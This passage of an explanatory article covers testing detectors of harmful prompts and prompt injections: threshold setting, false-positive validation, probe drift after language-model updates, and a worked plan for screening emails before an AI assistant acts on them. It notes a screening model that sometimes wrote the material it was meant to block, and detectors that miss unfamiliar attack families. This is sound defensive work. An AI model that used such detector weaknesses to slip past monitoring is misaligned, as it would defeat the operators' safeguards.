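The same model often failed to give a verdict. It flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, so it apparently gave no answer that Young's program could classify for the other 37.6%. In 11.1% of cases it wrote a long chat reply instead of a verdict, and sometimes produced the material it was supposed to screen for. A test should count missing verdicts separately, and the developer should decide in advance whether the system will block or pass those inputs.

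However new the prompts are, a fixed set of attacks overstates how well a detector protects against attackers who adapt to it.

### Setting the threshold and checking it

Setting a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% requires no attack data, but it does take a lot of harmless data. Kisielewicz and colleagues point out that with 10,000 harmless requests, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores. Chance could easily make the true rate a third higher or lower than intended. They used 73,491 requests, which puts about 73 scores above the threshold and cuts the typical error to about 12% of the intended rate.

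The developer then has to check the threshold on other harmless inputs, because it will always look right on the data used to set it. Suppose the detector flags none of n new inputs. If its true FPR were 0.1%, the probability of this result would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Zero false alarms in about 3,000 harmless inputs therefore supports an FPR below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

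A good detector can easily fail this test. If its true FPR is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 3,000 inputs. With a larger sample, the developer can allow a few false alarms and still support the same claim.

| False alarms allowed | Harmless inputs needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

With 17,000 inputs and up to ten false alarms allowed, the detector with an FPR of 0.05% would pass about 76% of the time.

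These numbers hold only if the inputs are independent samples of the traffic the detector will receive. Three thousand requests to one website are not independent samples, because false alarms can cluster on particular sites, as Jev's did. In Kisielewicz and colleagues' data, 68% of the harmless test requests had the same host, method and path as a request in the training set. Detectors trained on those requests might raise more false alarms on a site that wasn't in the training set. Testing them on websites kept entirely out of training would measure this.

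Every training run produces a different detector, which needs its own threshold and tests. Kisielewicz and colleagues got a different version of ModernBERT even when they repeated a run with the same random seed, because calculations on their graphics processor were not exactly reproducible. A developer should therefore keep and deploy the exact weights that passed the tests, rather than retrain with the same settings.

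Developers need to train a detector several times to find out how much the results vary. If one training run in five produces a detector that misses far more new attacks than the rest, a developer who does five runs has a 33% chance of not seeing a bad one. With ten runs, the chance is 11%.

### Checking again after a model update

A probe's FPR also needs checking after every update to the language model it reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured how FPR changed after 16 updates to public models, using two datasets for two of the updates and one for each of the rest. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts before each update, the FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

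The false positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when a probe trained on the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model, was used on the instruction-tuned version. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts form a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so that 1% of them exceed it. An update then raises every score, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, by 1.3 standard deviations. The prompts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. But the unchanged threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. In the real tests, the spread of the scores also changed.

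The opposite change, a fall in the FPR, is easier to overlook. When the researchers moved a probe from one instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B to the next, the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its former value, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who looked only at the FPR might have thought the probe had improved. AUROC again barely changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973.

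Counting flags on a stored set of harmless prompts is a simple way to detect both changes. In the first group of updates, across many layers of the models, this count identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC identified only 1.9% of them. The count also raised an alarm in 11.4% of the other cases.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average FPR back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests in that group. For a 1% target, that means between 0.98% and 1.02%. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. After an update from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned one, the probe with the new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6%. A developer needs labelled attacks to measure that loss.

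The risk probably depends on the type of update. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first group, in which most updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions. The second group mostly involved models that already followed instructions. But the researchers also changed the format of the prompts between the two groups, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

### A test plan for one detector

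Suppose a company wants to screen emails for prompt injections before its AI assistant acts on them. Its detector is a small neural network that takes the activations of the assistant's language model as input. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Decide what the detector has to achieve. The company receives 100,000 emails a day and its staff can review 100 false alarms, so the FPR must be below 0.1%. It also wants a recall of at least 80% on every kind of injection, including kinds that the detector hasn't trained on.
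2. Collect six months of harmless emails. Use the first four months for training, the fifth for setting thresholds and the sixth for the final test. Keep only one copy of each newsletter, and have two people check the labels on a sample from each month.
3. Insert injections from five families into real emails from the same months. For each attack, make a matching email with a harmless request in place of the injection.
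4. Train a classifier on everything except the words of the emails, such as their length, format and time of arrival. If it does much better than guessing, correct the data and run it again.
5. Leave out each family in turn and train the detector five times with different seeds, which makes 25 runs. Set each threshold using only harmless emails from the fifth month, then measure recall on the missing family.
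6. Train five detectors on all the families, choose one using data from the fifth month, and save its weights and threshold. Run it once on the sixth month's emails and once on harmless emails about security from sources that supplied no training data.

The number of attacks in step 5 matters as much as the number of harmless emails in step 6. Catching all of 14 independent attacks supports a recall above 80% at 95% confidence, because a detector with a recall of exactly 80% would catch all 14 only 4% of the time. Fourteen rewordings of one attack would be much weaker evidence.

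| Test | Result | The company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that can't see the words | AUROC of 0.90, because the injections made emails longer; 0.52 after the company replaced passages of equal length | Use the corrected data |
| 17,000 harmless emails from the sixth month | 7 flagged | Accept, since the FPR is below 0.08% at 95% confidence |
| 200 attack emails with a harmless request instead | 3 flagged | Accept |
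| 400 harmless emails about security | 60 flagged | Let the security team release its own flagged emails |
| Held-out families | Recall of 85% to 97% in every run for four families, but 35% to 70% for the fifth | Don't rely on this detector alone |

The number of false alarms is manageable, at about 41 a day. Many of them may affect the security team, whose ordinary mail resembles the 400 test emails, so the company makes it easy for that team to release legitimate emails that the detector has flagged.

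The fifth family is a more serious problem. Once the detector trains on examples of that family, it will probably catch most of those attacks, but the company can no longer use the family to test how the detector handles unfamiliar attacks. It would need a sixth family for that. In the meantime, the company makes the assistant ask the user before sending money or sharing files, whether or not the detector has flagged an email.

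The company keeps the 17,000 harmless emails and the test attacks. Before each update of the assistant's language model, it runs the emails through the new version and counts how many are flagged. If the count rises from 7 to 40, it resets the threshold on a separate set of harmless emails and measures recall again on the stored attacks. It also measures recall again if the count falls to zero, because the update may have lowered the scores of attacks as well as harmless emails.
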